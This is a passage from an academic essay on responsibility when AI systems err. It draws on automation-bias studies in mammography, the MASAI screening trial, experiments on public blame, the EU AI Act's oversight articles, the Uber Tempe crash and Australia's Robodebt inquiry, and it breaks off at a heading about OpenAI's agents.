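Let *p* be the share of the 40 for whom she rightly overrules the system, and *q* the share of the 120 for whom she wrongly overrules it. The number of missed cancers is then

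120 − 40*p* + 120*q*.

This is less than 120 only if *p* is more than three times *q*, so she has to be more than three times as likely to overrule the system when it is wrong as when it is right.

| How the doctor decides | Cancers saved, of the 40 | Cancers lost, of the 120 | Total missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She never overrules the system | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| She always overrules it | 40 | 120 | 200 |
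| She tosses a coin | 20 | 60 | 160 |
| She overrules it for 30 of the 40 and 40 of the 120 | 30 | 40 | 130 |
| She overrules it for 20 of the 40 and 12 of the 120 | 20 | 12 | 112 |
| She is always right about whom to believe | 40 | 0 | 80 |

The doctor who saves 30 of the 40 looks like an excellent overseer, but the patients would be better off if she never overruled the system. She may not realise this, because she will soon hear about the 30 cancers she found, while the 40 patients whose alarms she cancelled may not come back with symptoms for a year or more.

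The hospital could prevent this by letting her recall patients whom the system has cleared, but not cancel the system's alarms. Her decisions could then never raise the number of missed cancers above 120, but there would be more false alarms. If the hospital screens 200,000 people and she wrongly suspects cancer in 2 percent of the 199,000 who are healthy, it would recall about 4,000 healthy people to find the 40 cancers, or about 100 for each cancer. That might be worth it if the further test is quick and harmless.

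If she has to settle disagreements and cannot meet the three-to-one standard, her best option is to let every result stand. It would then be wrong to blame her for the 40, because trying to save them would have left at least as many other patients undiagnosed. She can change any result but does not know enough to use this power well.

She would still be responsible for reading carefully when the hospital asks her to, and for saying so if she realises that she cannot tell when the system is wrong, because the managers may be counting on her as a safeguard. If they already know this and still tell patients that a doctor has checked every result, they are misleading the patients, and her signature does not make that her fault.

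### How people and programs do together

Real overseers often fall short of the standard. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured performance on a task by people alone, by an AI system alone, and by the two together. The table gives the average differences in performance, measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

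| Comparison | Average difference |
| --- | --- |
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

In more than 95 percent of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as an overseeing doctor does. One research group used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and people who could see the AI's answer 69 percent. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and people who could see the AI's answer 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

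When a system was better than people, involving a person made it less accurate on average, which is a problem for anyone who wants people to oversee such systems. Showing people the system's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference. However, the results varied widely, the systems dated from 2023 or earlier, and laboratory tasks may not resemble the way hospitals use AI. Vaccaro and colleagues think results may improve if the person and the system each do the part of the task they do best, but only three of the experiments had tried this.

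### Reading with a wrong answer on the screen

One reason for these losses is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is evidence that it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

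| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The drop is very large, but it is unclear how much of it the suggestions caused. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers did not measure how the radiologists performed without suggestions, so some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to read. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the system was simulated, so the figures do not carry over directly to clinical practice.

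*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) did measure unaided performance. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they examined the same cases with marks from a commercial AI program, which had missed the cancer in 14 of them. The median reader found 71 percent of those 14 cancers (about ten) without the program and 39 percent (between five and six) with it. Eye tracking showed that the readers fixed their gaze slightly less often on these scans when they used the program.

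The fall is hard to explain without the program, because the readers had already seen every case once, which should have made the second round easier. But the experiment was small, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes it as a pilot and reports that the researchers advised interpreting it with care. Nearly a quarter of the cases were cancers the program had missed, a far higher share than any reader would see in ordinary screening.

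The program's false alarms did no such damage. The median reader correctly cleared 21 percent of the healthy cases that the program wrongly marked when reading without it, and 39 percent when reading with it. This may be because a mark shows the reader where to look, and she can then decide that nothing is wrong there. When the program misses a tumour, no mark draws her attention to it.

False alarms do mislead some people, though. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for bulging blood vessels. Of the scans on which the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called 63 percent unremarkable without its help and 23 percent with it. Very experienced readers called 63 percent unremarkable both times. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* mentions a study from Milan in which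 radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice about mammograms in roughly a third of cases.

This matters for the 40 patients whose tumours the system did not mark. If a doctor's performance fell by the same proportion as the performance of Taib and colleagues' readers, she would find only about 22 of these patients' tumours with the system's results in front of her, instead of all 40. The calculation is crude, but it suggests that a hospital cannot assume its doctors will catch the tumours they used to catch just because they still look at the scans.

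Whether she would be to blame for the other 18 depends on what she could have done about the bias. She did not decide to look less carefully, and the radiologist Pesapane observes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that people do not notice automation bias in themselves. He advises radiologists to form their own opinion before they open the program's output. If the doctor knows this advice and could easily follow it, she is careless to ignore it. If the hospital's software shows the marks as soon as she opens the scan, whoever chose the software or left it set up that way is at fault.

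### Trials in which the combination worked

Other studies are more encouraging. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 mammograms, half from women with breast cancer, and on average distinguished the two groups better with AI support than without. Pesapane mentions another study from the summer of 2026, in which AI brought the cancer detection rate of general radiologists closer to that of breast specialists. He thinks such findings are compatible with Taib and colleagues' because performance depends on how the person and the program work together.

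The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to ordinary screening or screening with AI. In the ordinary group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram for risk, used the score to send it to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious places for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results.

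| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Cancers that doctors find between two screenings are the best available sign of what screening missed, although some grew only after the earlier screening. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes this as fewer missed cancers, but the difference could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, and it did. The share of cancers found at screening was significantly higher in the AI group, and according to Lund University the radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do.

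MASAI shows that radiologists with a program can do better than radiologists without one. It did not test the program alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on it, and the published results do not report how often they overruled it or whether they were right to. It is still a good model for the invented hospital because at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so each woman could ask someone who had looked at her images why they seemed normal.

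People may also be quicker to correct a machine than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a radiologist gave a second reading after either an AI system or another radiologist had given the first. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had made it. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI, at 80.8 percent against 85.0 percent, because the AI's chosen setting produced too many false alarms for the second readers to offset. By this measure, patients were worse off even though the second readers were better at correcting the AI, so a hospital has to measure the final result to know whether its patients are safe.

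### The moral crumple zone

People outside the hospital may not know of this evidence, so the overseeing doctor may still become the scapegoat if something goes wrong. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a complicated automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the company behind it.

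One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot switched off, leaving control to a crew with little practice in flying by hand at that altitude. The pilots made serious mistakes, but other people had designed the automation that left them so little practice and handed over control during an emergency. Commentators have made similar points about the safety driver in the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona.

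Oversight can create a crumple zone even when everybody means well. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka quotes Karen Yeung's 2019 report for the Council of Europe, which warns that overseers may understandably be reluctant to intervene, and that developers and organisations can then use them as scapegoats. Susienka adds that overruling a system undermines the efficiency it was bought for. If the doctor overrules one result in five and spends ten minutes on each of those, her manager will soon question whether the program is worth paying for.

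People are sometimes right to blame the overseer. A doctor who approves a day's results without opening any of the scans is at fault if she had the time and ability to read the scans. She becomes a moral crumple zone when people blame her for failing to do what nobody in her position could have done.

### Laws that require an overseer

In 2022 Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that required people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies call for, and that the policies therefore make it seem acceptable to use faulty algorithms. The policies also make it easier for agencies and suppliers to shift responsibility to the staff who use the algorithms. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works.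 He also proposed that the public should be able to review this justification before the agency goes ahead.

Under Green's proposal, the hospital's managers could no longer reassure patients just by saying that a doctor may overrule the system. They would have to run a trial and show that fewer than 120 cancers go undetected when she does. This seems reasonable to ask of a large health service, but a small hospital could hardly afford its own trial and would have to rely on someone else's, which may have involved different scanners and more experienced doctors.

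The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach. Its Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do so must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally,
- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret the output correctly,
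- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system in a particular case, and
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, which probably includes a screening system sold as a medical device.

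The two articles deal fairly well with authority and information. They are vaguer about time, since "support" need not mean ten minutes for each scan, and they cannot give anyone discernment. The law can require that a doctor be aware of automation bias, but a doctor who knows she is prone to miss what the program missed still does not know which scan to recheck. Green's objection therefore applies to Article 14 as well, unless regulators ask for evidence that overseers catch errors.

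### Answering for the system and stopping it

A defender of oversight can accept all this evidence and reply that oversight has more important purposes than correcting individual results. Even if the doctor cannot tell which of today's results are wrong, she can answer for how the hospital uses the system and stop it when it has clearly gone wrong.

To stop the system at the right time, the doctor overseeing it needs to notice patterns, which is much easier than judging single scans. If the hospital finds 880 cancers a year with the system's help, that is about 73 a month, and chance will rarely change the monthly figure by more than about 20. If the system starts to miss half of these cancers after a software update, the figure falls to about 37. A doctor who follows the numbers can see within a month or two that something is wrong, and suspend the system before it has failed hundreds of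 patients. If she sees the figures and does nothing, she is to blame for many of the cancers it misses after that.

The same method would not have revealed the 40 cancers a year, because three or four a month are too few to distinguish from chance variation. Finding them would still take second readings. The defence therefore works for large and sudden failures, but for smaller ones only if the managers give the overseer more evidence.

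The radiologist can also answer to patients for her own part by explaining what she checked and whether she had ever doubted the system. Pesapane recommends writing a line whenever the radiologist and the program disagree and one overrules the other. After a year, this record would help her answer truthfully and show the hospital where the program tends to fail. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people should welcome this kind of accountability, unlike blame, because explaining our reasons to one another is part of living together.

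Being answerable may even make her a better overseer. Dratsch told RSNA, the radiologists' society that published his experiment, that automation bias can decrease when users feel accountable for their own decisions. The hospital therefore has a reason to ask her regularly how she reached hers. This does not justify blaming her for every tumour the system misses, and a doctor who expects such blame might protect herself by recalling far too many healthy people.

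Susienka would ask for more than an explanation. She thinks a person who makes a life-changing decision about somebody else must "bear the moral weight" of it, which means endorsing the decision as her own and recognising what it will mean for the other person's life. On her view, this matters even when the decision is correct, and a doctor who merely reports a program's conclusion has not borne that weight. Susienka doubts that the power to override a program is enough. Her argument is more persuasive for a doctor who tells a patient that treatment is no longer worthwhile than for routine screening, where patients rarely meet the person who reads their scans. But a doctor who has to tell one of the 40 that the hospital missed her cancer is in the kind of situation Susienka has in mind, and a printed letter would be a poor substitute for hearing it from the doctor.

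The overseer's power to stop the system also depends on what the hospital would do without it. Stopping it for no good reason would be a mistake, because doctors miss more cancers without it. And if the hospital employs fewer radiologists because the system saves reading time, there may be nobody to take over. The overseer would then have to choose between a system she no longer trusts and no screening at all, and the managers who cut the posts would be responsible for leaving her with that choice.

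## How people assign blame and feel responsible when AI is involved

If the hospital's system fails and a newspaper reports it, readers may blame the managers who cut the radiologists' posts, the doctor who let the results stand, or just the software. Psychologists can study whom readers blame, and also whether the managers and the doctor took less care because a machine shared the work. The two questions can have different answers. The public might blame a doctor as harshly as ever while she feels hardly responsible, or she might feel terrible about an error that everyone else blames on the computer.

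### Bystanders who heard a seizure

Research on how people act when others could act instead goes back to the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in the 1960s. Barleben and O’Mahony, in *Bystander Effect*, describe how psychologists began to ask why neighbours who were thought to have heard her cries did not help. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. One of the other speakers, actually a recording, seemed to have a seizure and begged for help. Of the 13 students who thought nobody else could hear, 85 percent reported it before the voice was cut off, compared with 62 percent of the 26 who thought one other person was listening and 31 percent of the 13 who thought four were. Those who stayed in their rooms were not indifferent, and many had trembling hands. Students in the larger groups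 said they had known others were listening but that it had made no difference to them.

The victim was not necessarily worse off with more listeners. If each of *n* people helps with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them helps is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each of five people independently has a 0.31 probability of helping, the chance that at least one helps is about 84 percent, almost the same as with one person alone. But help would come later. After 45 seconds, about half of the students who thought they were alone had gone for help, and none of those who thought four others were listening had. The hospital's patients are worse off than the seizure victim in one respect, because every student heard the seizure, whereas nobody at the hospital notices a missed tumour unless somebody has the job of looking for it.

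Later researchers found the same pattern in real emergencies, such as drug overdoses and cardiac arrests. In one experiment, however, people did not hold back if they believed the other bystander was unable to help. If machines affect people in the same way, a doctor will be more inclined to leave the search for tumours to a program she thinks is good at it.

### Drivers and automated cars

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) asked Americans about hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had two drivers, one who steered and one who watched and was supposed to correct mistakes. Either driver could be a person or the car itself. In some crashes, only the second driver made a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian the car would otherwise have missed. In others, both made mistakes: the first driver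 failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second failed to step in. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings. Some participants rated the company that made the car instead of the car.

When only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver heavily, and it made no reliable difference whether the driver was a person or a machine. When both had, they blamed the machine less than the person. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, an earlier version of the article, give the average ratings from a study with 779 participants. In these stories, whoever was driving failed to avoid the pedestrian:

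| Who was driving | Rating of the person in the car | Rating of the car or its maker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person alone | 76 | 36 |
| The person, with the car as backup | 73 | 49 |
| The car, with the person as backup | 70 | 60 |
| The car alone | 33 | 76 |

The person's rating is nearly the same in the first three rows, but the machine's rating falls when a person shares the driving. So these participants took some blame off the machine without shifting it to anyone else, whereas Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone might lead one to expect the human to be blamed more.

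The 33 points for a person in a self-driving car are strange, since she only sat in it. Awad and colleagues suggest that people may think she accepted some responsibility by getting in. But participants also gave 36 points to an ordinary car or its maker when only the human driver had made a mistake. Perhaps people hesitate to choose the bottom of a scale when somebody has died. If so, a rating of 30 may not mean much.

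The difference between person and machine also varied widely between studies. It was about 17 points out of 100 in the first two, whose participants did short paid tasks online, and about 11 when the stories looked like newspaper articles. In a representative sample of 2,000 Americans, it was only 2.6 points. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will let car makers off too lightly, and they suggest that federal law may have to set the safety standards instead. A 2.6-point difference is a weak reason for such a law, though there may be good ones. The first two studies also date from 2017, when probably few participants had ever been in such a car.

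The overseeing doctor resembles the person who acts as backup, because the screening system goes first and she can correct it. The studies suggest that the public would blame her at least as much as the system's developer if she and the system both missed a tumour. However, the drivers in the stories could have avoided the pedestrian, and participants heard nothing that would excuse them. A doctor who cannot tell when the system is wrong has an excuse, and these studies don't show how much weight people would give it. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) summarises other experiments, which found that people who monitor an AI system receive less blame for wrongdoing than people who work without one.

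### Outrage at discrimination

Some harms make people angry because of the attitude behind them. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues told participants about a technology company that hired almost no women. In one version someone at the company rated women's applications lower than men's, and in the other a program that had learned by itself did so. Among 770 Americans, average outrage at the discrimination was 73 out of 100 when a person had done the rating and 61 when the program had, a small-to-medium difference of 0.42 standard deviations. The difference was not statistically significant among the first 240 participants, so the researchers enlarged the sample. A similar study of about 1,500 people in the United Kingdom found a smaller difference of 0.26 standard deviations.

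Participants also thought the program was less prejudiced than the person, which statistically accounted for the difference in outrage. This difference does not seem to come from ignorance about AI. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, only those with average or above-average self-reported knowledge of AI were less outraged at the program than at the person.

The benefit to the company is less clear. In another study, 458 participants rated their outrage at a company before and after they heard of discrimination. At first, they were more outraged at a company that screened applicants with a program than at one that used a person (24 points against 11). Afterwards, the difference was no longer significant (65 against 60). In a further study, 211 participants compared two companies, one that screened applicants with a program and one that used a person. Participants who read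 that both companies discriminated against women were slightly less negative about the one with the program (54 against 60). Those who read that both hired unusually many women gave the one with the program less credit. In a final study, participants were less likely to hold a company legally liable for discrimination by a program than for discrimination by a person.

The explanation is also disputed. In four studies with 1,252 participants, Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022, *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*) found that people attributed more sexism to an algorithm than to a person who had discriminated in the same way. Bigman worked on both projects, so the disagreement is not between rival laboratories. People's impressions of what happens inside a program may depend on how the experimenter describes the program.

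Neither result is much help in predicting how patients would react to a missed tumour. A tired doctor who overlooks one has no ill will towards the patient, and neither does a program, so if outrage depends on motive, patients might be about equally angry in both cases.

### Punishing people who relied on a machine

Feier and colleagues let participants punish one another with real money. Each participant solved ten puzzles and then chose whether her own answers or a substitute's would determine a third person's earnings. The substitute was another person for some participants and an algorithm for others. The researchers had programmed the algorithm to do exactly as well as the people in the room. Afterwards the third person could raise or lower the chooser's pay.

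After a bad outcome, people who had delegated the puzzles to the algorithm fared significantly better than people who had delegated them to another participant, but after a good outcome the choice made no difference. Malice is unlikely to explain this, since nobody had reason to suspect a fellow student of getting puzzles wrong out of spite. Feier and colleagues raise the possibility that people see a machine's failure as further outside the delegator's control than another person's failure. That would have been a mistake in this experiment, because the algorithm was exactly as reliable as the people.

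A more recent experiment, *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?* (2025), did not find the same leniency. Observers saw people who had acted selfishly on an AI system's advice as more responsible than those who had done so on a person's advice, but did not punish them more or less harshly. What the advice recommended did affect the punishment.

The two experiments may be compatible, because someone who takes advice still makes the decision, whereas someone who delegates uses the machine's work in place of her own. Earp and colleagues' experiment also fits this explanation, since Robin chose to publish the harmful post and got no leniency for having used a language model.

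If this is the right explanation, using a program protects people from blame mainly when they hand the decision over completely. A doctor who read a scan and then accepted the program's result would get no leniency, but managers who let the program clear patients by itself might get some. That would be bad, since the managers had more control over what happened to the 40 than the doctor. This prediction is a guess based on experiments in which people risked small sums of money and nobody's health was at stake.

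### Whether people behave worse with a machine

Observers' leniency would be dangerous if people exploited it, but participants in Feier and colleagues' experiment were no more likely to delegate to the algorithm than to another person. They apparently did not foresee that others would treat them more gently for delegating to the algorithm.

Oliver Kirchkamp and Christina Strobel (2019) studied how responsible people feel using a version of the dictator game, in which one side decides how to divide some money and the other has to accept the result. The deciding player made the choice jointly with either another person or a machine. Feier and colleagues report that these players' feelings of responsibility and guilt did not differ significantly between the two cases. Players made somewhat fewer selfish choices with a machine, but the difference could have been due to chance.

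This null result does not show that people feel as responsible with a machine as they do alone, because it only compares one kind of partner with another. If sharing a decision with a person makes people feel less responsible, as the bystander experiment might suggest, sharing it with a machine might have the same effect, and the comparison would still show no difference. Questionnaires are also a poor guide to this kind of influence. Darley and Latané's students wrongly said that the other listeners had made no difference to them.

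In Köbis and colleagues' 2025 dice experiments, people asked for no more cheating from a machine than from a person, which is consistent with the older results. But the experiments also show that giving a task to a machine can weaken people's restraint considerably when the instructions can be vague, even if they feel no differently about machines than about people.

Participants in these experiments were tempted to take too much money, whereas a doctor overseeing an AI is tempted to look less carefully. Experiments on automation bias are closer to the doctor's situation, but a doctor who looks less carefully because the AI has marked nothing on the scan may still feel fully responsible.

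### What the experiments can settle

Many arguments about responsibility gaps start from the intuition that someone should be responsible for a harm, and experiments can show how widely people share it and how easily it changes. Danaher predicted that people would want to punish robots or their makers. The ratings of automated cars are consistent with this, since participants blamed a car that drove alone, or its maker, as much as they blamed a human who drove alone. Danaher also feared that anger with no proper target would fall on the wrong people. Feier and colleagues mention a possible example from Arizona, where a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. Afterwards, people attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with her death.

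The weaker outrage at discriminating programs, by contrast, suggests that the retribution gap may be smaller. If people demand less blame when a machine does the harm, their demand is less likely to exceed the blame that can fairly be assigned. But weaker outrage might also relieve companies of pressure they deserve.

People's intuitions about blame when machines are involved shift depending on whether there is a second driver, whether the question is about the act or the company, and whether someone made the decision with advice from the machine or delegated it. A philosopher might argue that someone must be to blame for the 40 missed cancers because it would be intolerable if nobody were. Her argument relies on a reaction that may depend on how she described the case.

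The experiments also leave out the case that matters most to the dispute, in which nobody did anything clearly wrong. The human driver and the automated car both made a clear mistake, and the person who rated women lower was plainly doing wrong. In the hardest version of the hospital example, the developer and the managers took due care and the doctor could not have known. A researcher could present that version to members of the public, telling half of them that a program missed the tumour and the other half that a careful doctor did. If both groups felt an equally strong desire to blame somebody, that desire would have little to do with AI.

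No survey can show who is actually responsible. If nine out of ten people blamed the overseeing doctor, that would be a good reason to protect her from them, but it would not enable her to tell which results were wrong. Feier and colleagues accept that their findings may not be morally significant by themselves, since people can punish without justification. But they add that moral arguments often need factual premises, such as premises about what people can do.

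That is probably where psychology helps most. The experiments on automation bias show how hard it is to notice a tumour after a program has missed it, which matters to whether the doctor is blameworthy, even if nobody blames her. The bystander experiment matters to the managers' responsibility because it shows that people hold back when they think somebody else may act, and anyone who runs a hospital should know this. If the managers ask the whole department to watch for missed cancers and put nobody in charge, they can foresee that it may not get done. The experiment does less to excuse the people who hold back. A student who heard the seizure could have walked down the corridor, however many others she thought were listening.

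### If blaming makes people responsible

Followers of Peter Strawson reject a sharp distinction between whom people blame and who is responsible. They think that experiments on how people blame are studies of the practice that makes people responsible, and that philosophers have no independent standard for calling the public mistaken.

Some of the findings fit Strawson's view that resentment responds to the ill will or indifference people show us. Someone who treads on my hand by accident may hurt me as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but I resent only the contempt. Bigman and colleagues' participants seem to have reacted in this way, because they were less outraged where they saw less prejudice. A Strawsonian would say that people are right not to resent a program as they would resent a bigot, so educators and courts shouldn't treat this reaction as a bias to correct. People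 may well resent a company that didn't care what its program did.

Other findings are harder for Strawsonians to accept as they stand. A car company's rating fell from 76 to 60 or less when a human had also made a mistake, even though the car failed to avoid the pedestrian in both cases. It would be odd if a customer's inattention really made the company less responsible. Strawsonians can reply that criticising each other's judgements is part of our practice of blaming. We tell each other that a judgement was unfair or overlooked something, and people often change their minds. On this view, someone is responsible because blaming them would survive such criticism, not because of the first number a person picks on a scale.

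This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the existing experiments less useful to Strawsonians than they first appear. Participants gave their ratings after reading a few paragraphs about strangers. They heard no explanation from the driver, such as that the sun was in her eyes, or from the company about its tests. An experiment closer to Strawson's idea would ask patients whom they blamed, let the hospital explain why it adopted the system, and then ask them again. If most of them stopped blaming the hospital, a Strawsonian could treat that as evidence that it was not blameworthy. Those who think that control and knowledge determine blameworthiness would still want to check whether the explanation was true, and on reflection most Strawsonians probably would too.

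## What inquiries, courts and laws have done

Official investigators can spend months on a case, read internal emails and question the people involved, so they learn far more about who controlled what and who knew what than the participants in these experiments did. If responsibility gaps are common, some thorough investigations should find nobody at fault.

All three investigations described here found things that people should have done differently. This is weak evidence against responsibility gaps in general, because governments rarely pay for an inquiry unless somebody already suspects a fault, so a carefully tested program that misses a tumour does not get one. But the cases are a good test of the excuse that nobody could have predicted the harm.

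### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driven by an automated system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Bus & Motorcoach News reports that the system tracked her until the crash but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. According to Fortune (2019), the system's design did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off the car maker's emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Uber relied on the operator to brake in an emergency, but the system could not alert her to one. The previous autumn, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to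 one.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, spent twenty months on the case. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone. It lists as contributing factors that Uber had assessed the risks badly, supervised its operators poorly, and done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. The NTSB traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also criticised Arizona for overseeing such tests too loosely, and noted that Herzberg was impaired and had crossed outside a crosswalk.

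The criminal outcome was much narrower. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Other prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter less than two weeks after the crash.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least lessen the impact. The doctor who oversees the screening system often cannot tell when it is wrong, but anyone can see a person in the road. Vasquez therefore had a kind of control that the doctor lacks and failed to use it, so she was not simply a scapegoat, or moral crumple zone.

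Uber's managers had control too. They could have kept the second operator or checked more often whether operators were looking at the road. People are well known to lose concentration when they watch a machine and rarely have to intervene, so Vasquez's lapse was a foreseeable result of how Uber had arranged her work. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber made this claim with hindsight, but engineers could have known before the crash that people cross roads away from crosswalks.

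There was no responsibility gap in the philosophers' sense in Tempe, because enough people were at fault. But the consequences did not match the faults the investigators found. Criminal law has offences that cover a driver who does not watch the road, but it is much harder to apply one to a company whose managers each allowed safety to slip a little. Anyone who knew only the verdict would think that one inattentive woman had caused Herzberg's death.

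The NTSB looks for causes so that it can recommend improvements, and federal law bars claimants from using its reports as evidence in suits for damages. Its list of causes includes Herzberg's own crossing, so it is not a list of people at fault. Keeping investigations separate from blame probably helps investigators get honest answers, but a family that wants to know who was to blame has to work it out from a report written for another purpose.

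### Robodebt

The software in Uber's car was complicated and may have confused everyone involved. The Australian government's Robodebt scheme did harm on a much larger scale with arithmetic that was easy to check. It began in 2015 and was meant to recover money that the government had overpaid to people on welfare.

The scheme relied heavily on income averaging. The system divided a person's annual income from her tax records by the 26 fortnights in a year, then compared the result with what she had reported while receiving benefits. A student might earn nothing for 13 fortnights while living on benefits, then find a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Her income for the year would be A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits and calculate a debt, although she had reported everything correctly.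 She would then have to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips from several years earlier.

According to InQueensland (2023), the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The government had expected the scheme to save A$4.7 billion, but it saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's banking regulator, adds that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it until November 2019.

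A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former judge, investigated who was responsible. The Department of Human Services had developed the scheme, and Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later Prime Minister, had proposed it to the cabinet. Holmes called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as The New Daily (2023) reports. She linked at least three suicides to the scheme.

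Holmes asked what each person had done and known, much as Thompson had recommended for the problem of many hands. According to The Daily Aus' *'Crude and cruel'*, she concluded that Morrison had failed to ask obvious questions about whether the scheme was legal, and that Michael Keenan had failed to satisfy himself that it was. But she found that Marise Payne, who had also been a minister responsible for the scheme, could not reasonably have been expected to know about the legal concerns. This difference reflects the epistemic condition, which cleared Payne but counted against others in similar posts. Morrison rejected the findings against him.

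Holmes put her recommendations for investigating particular people in a sealed chapter, which the government released almost two and a half years later. Canberra Daily reports that she had referred Morrison and several senior public servants to other bodies, which have finished their investigations. One of them, the Australian Public Service Commission, announced in 2024 that twelve current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct. It could penalise only the current officials. Taxpayers bore the cost of the A$1.2 billion settlement that the government agreed to with the victims in 2020, most of it in refunds and cancelled debts.

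Robodebt supports Llorca Albareda's claim that much of what people attribute to AI is the older problem of many hands. The case resembles a responsibility gap because dozens of people took part, a computer sent out the demands, and probably nobody wanted to charge people for debts they did not owe. But the system used no machine learning, and its calculation was not opaque. Anyone who divided a student's income by 26 could see what would go wrong, and some officials had received advice that the scheme might be illegal.

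It also suggests that the older problem is often finding out who was at fault. Holmes could do so, but she needed almost a year, a budget of about A$30 million and the power to summon witnesses. Forty patients who think a hospital's managers ignored a risk will not get an inquiry like that, and if nobody can afford to uncover the fault, they may be little better off than if nobody had been at fault.

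### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

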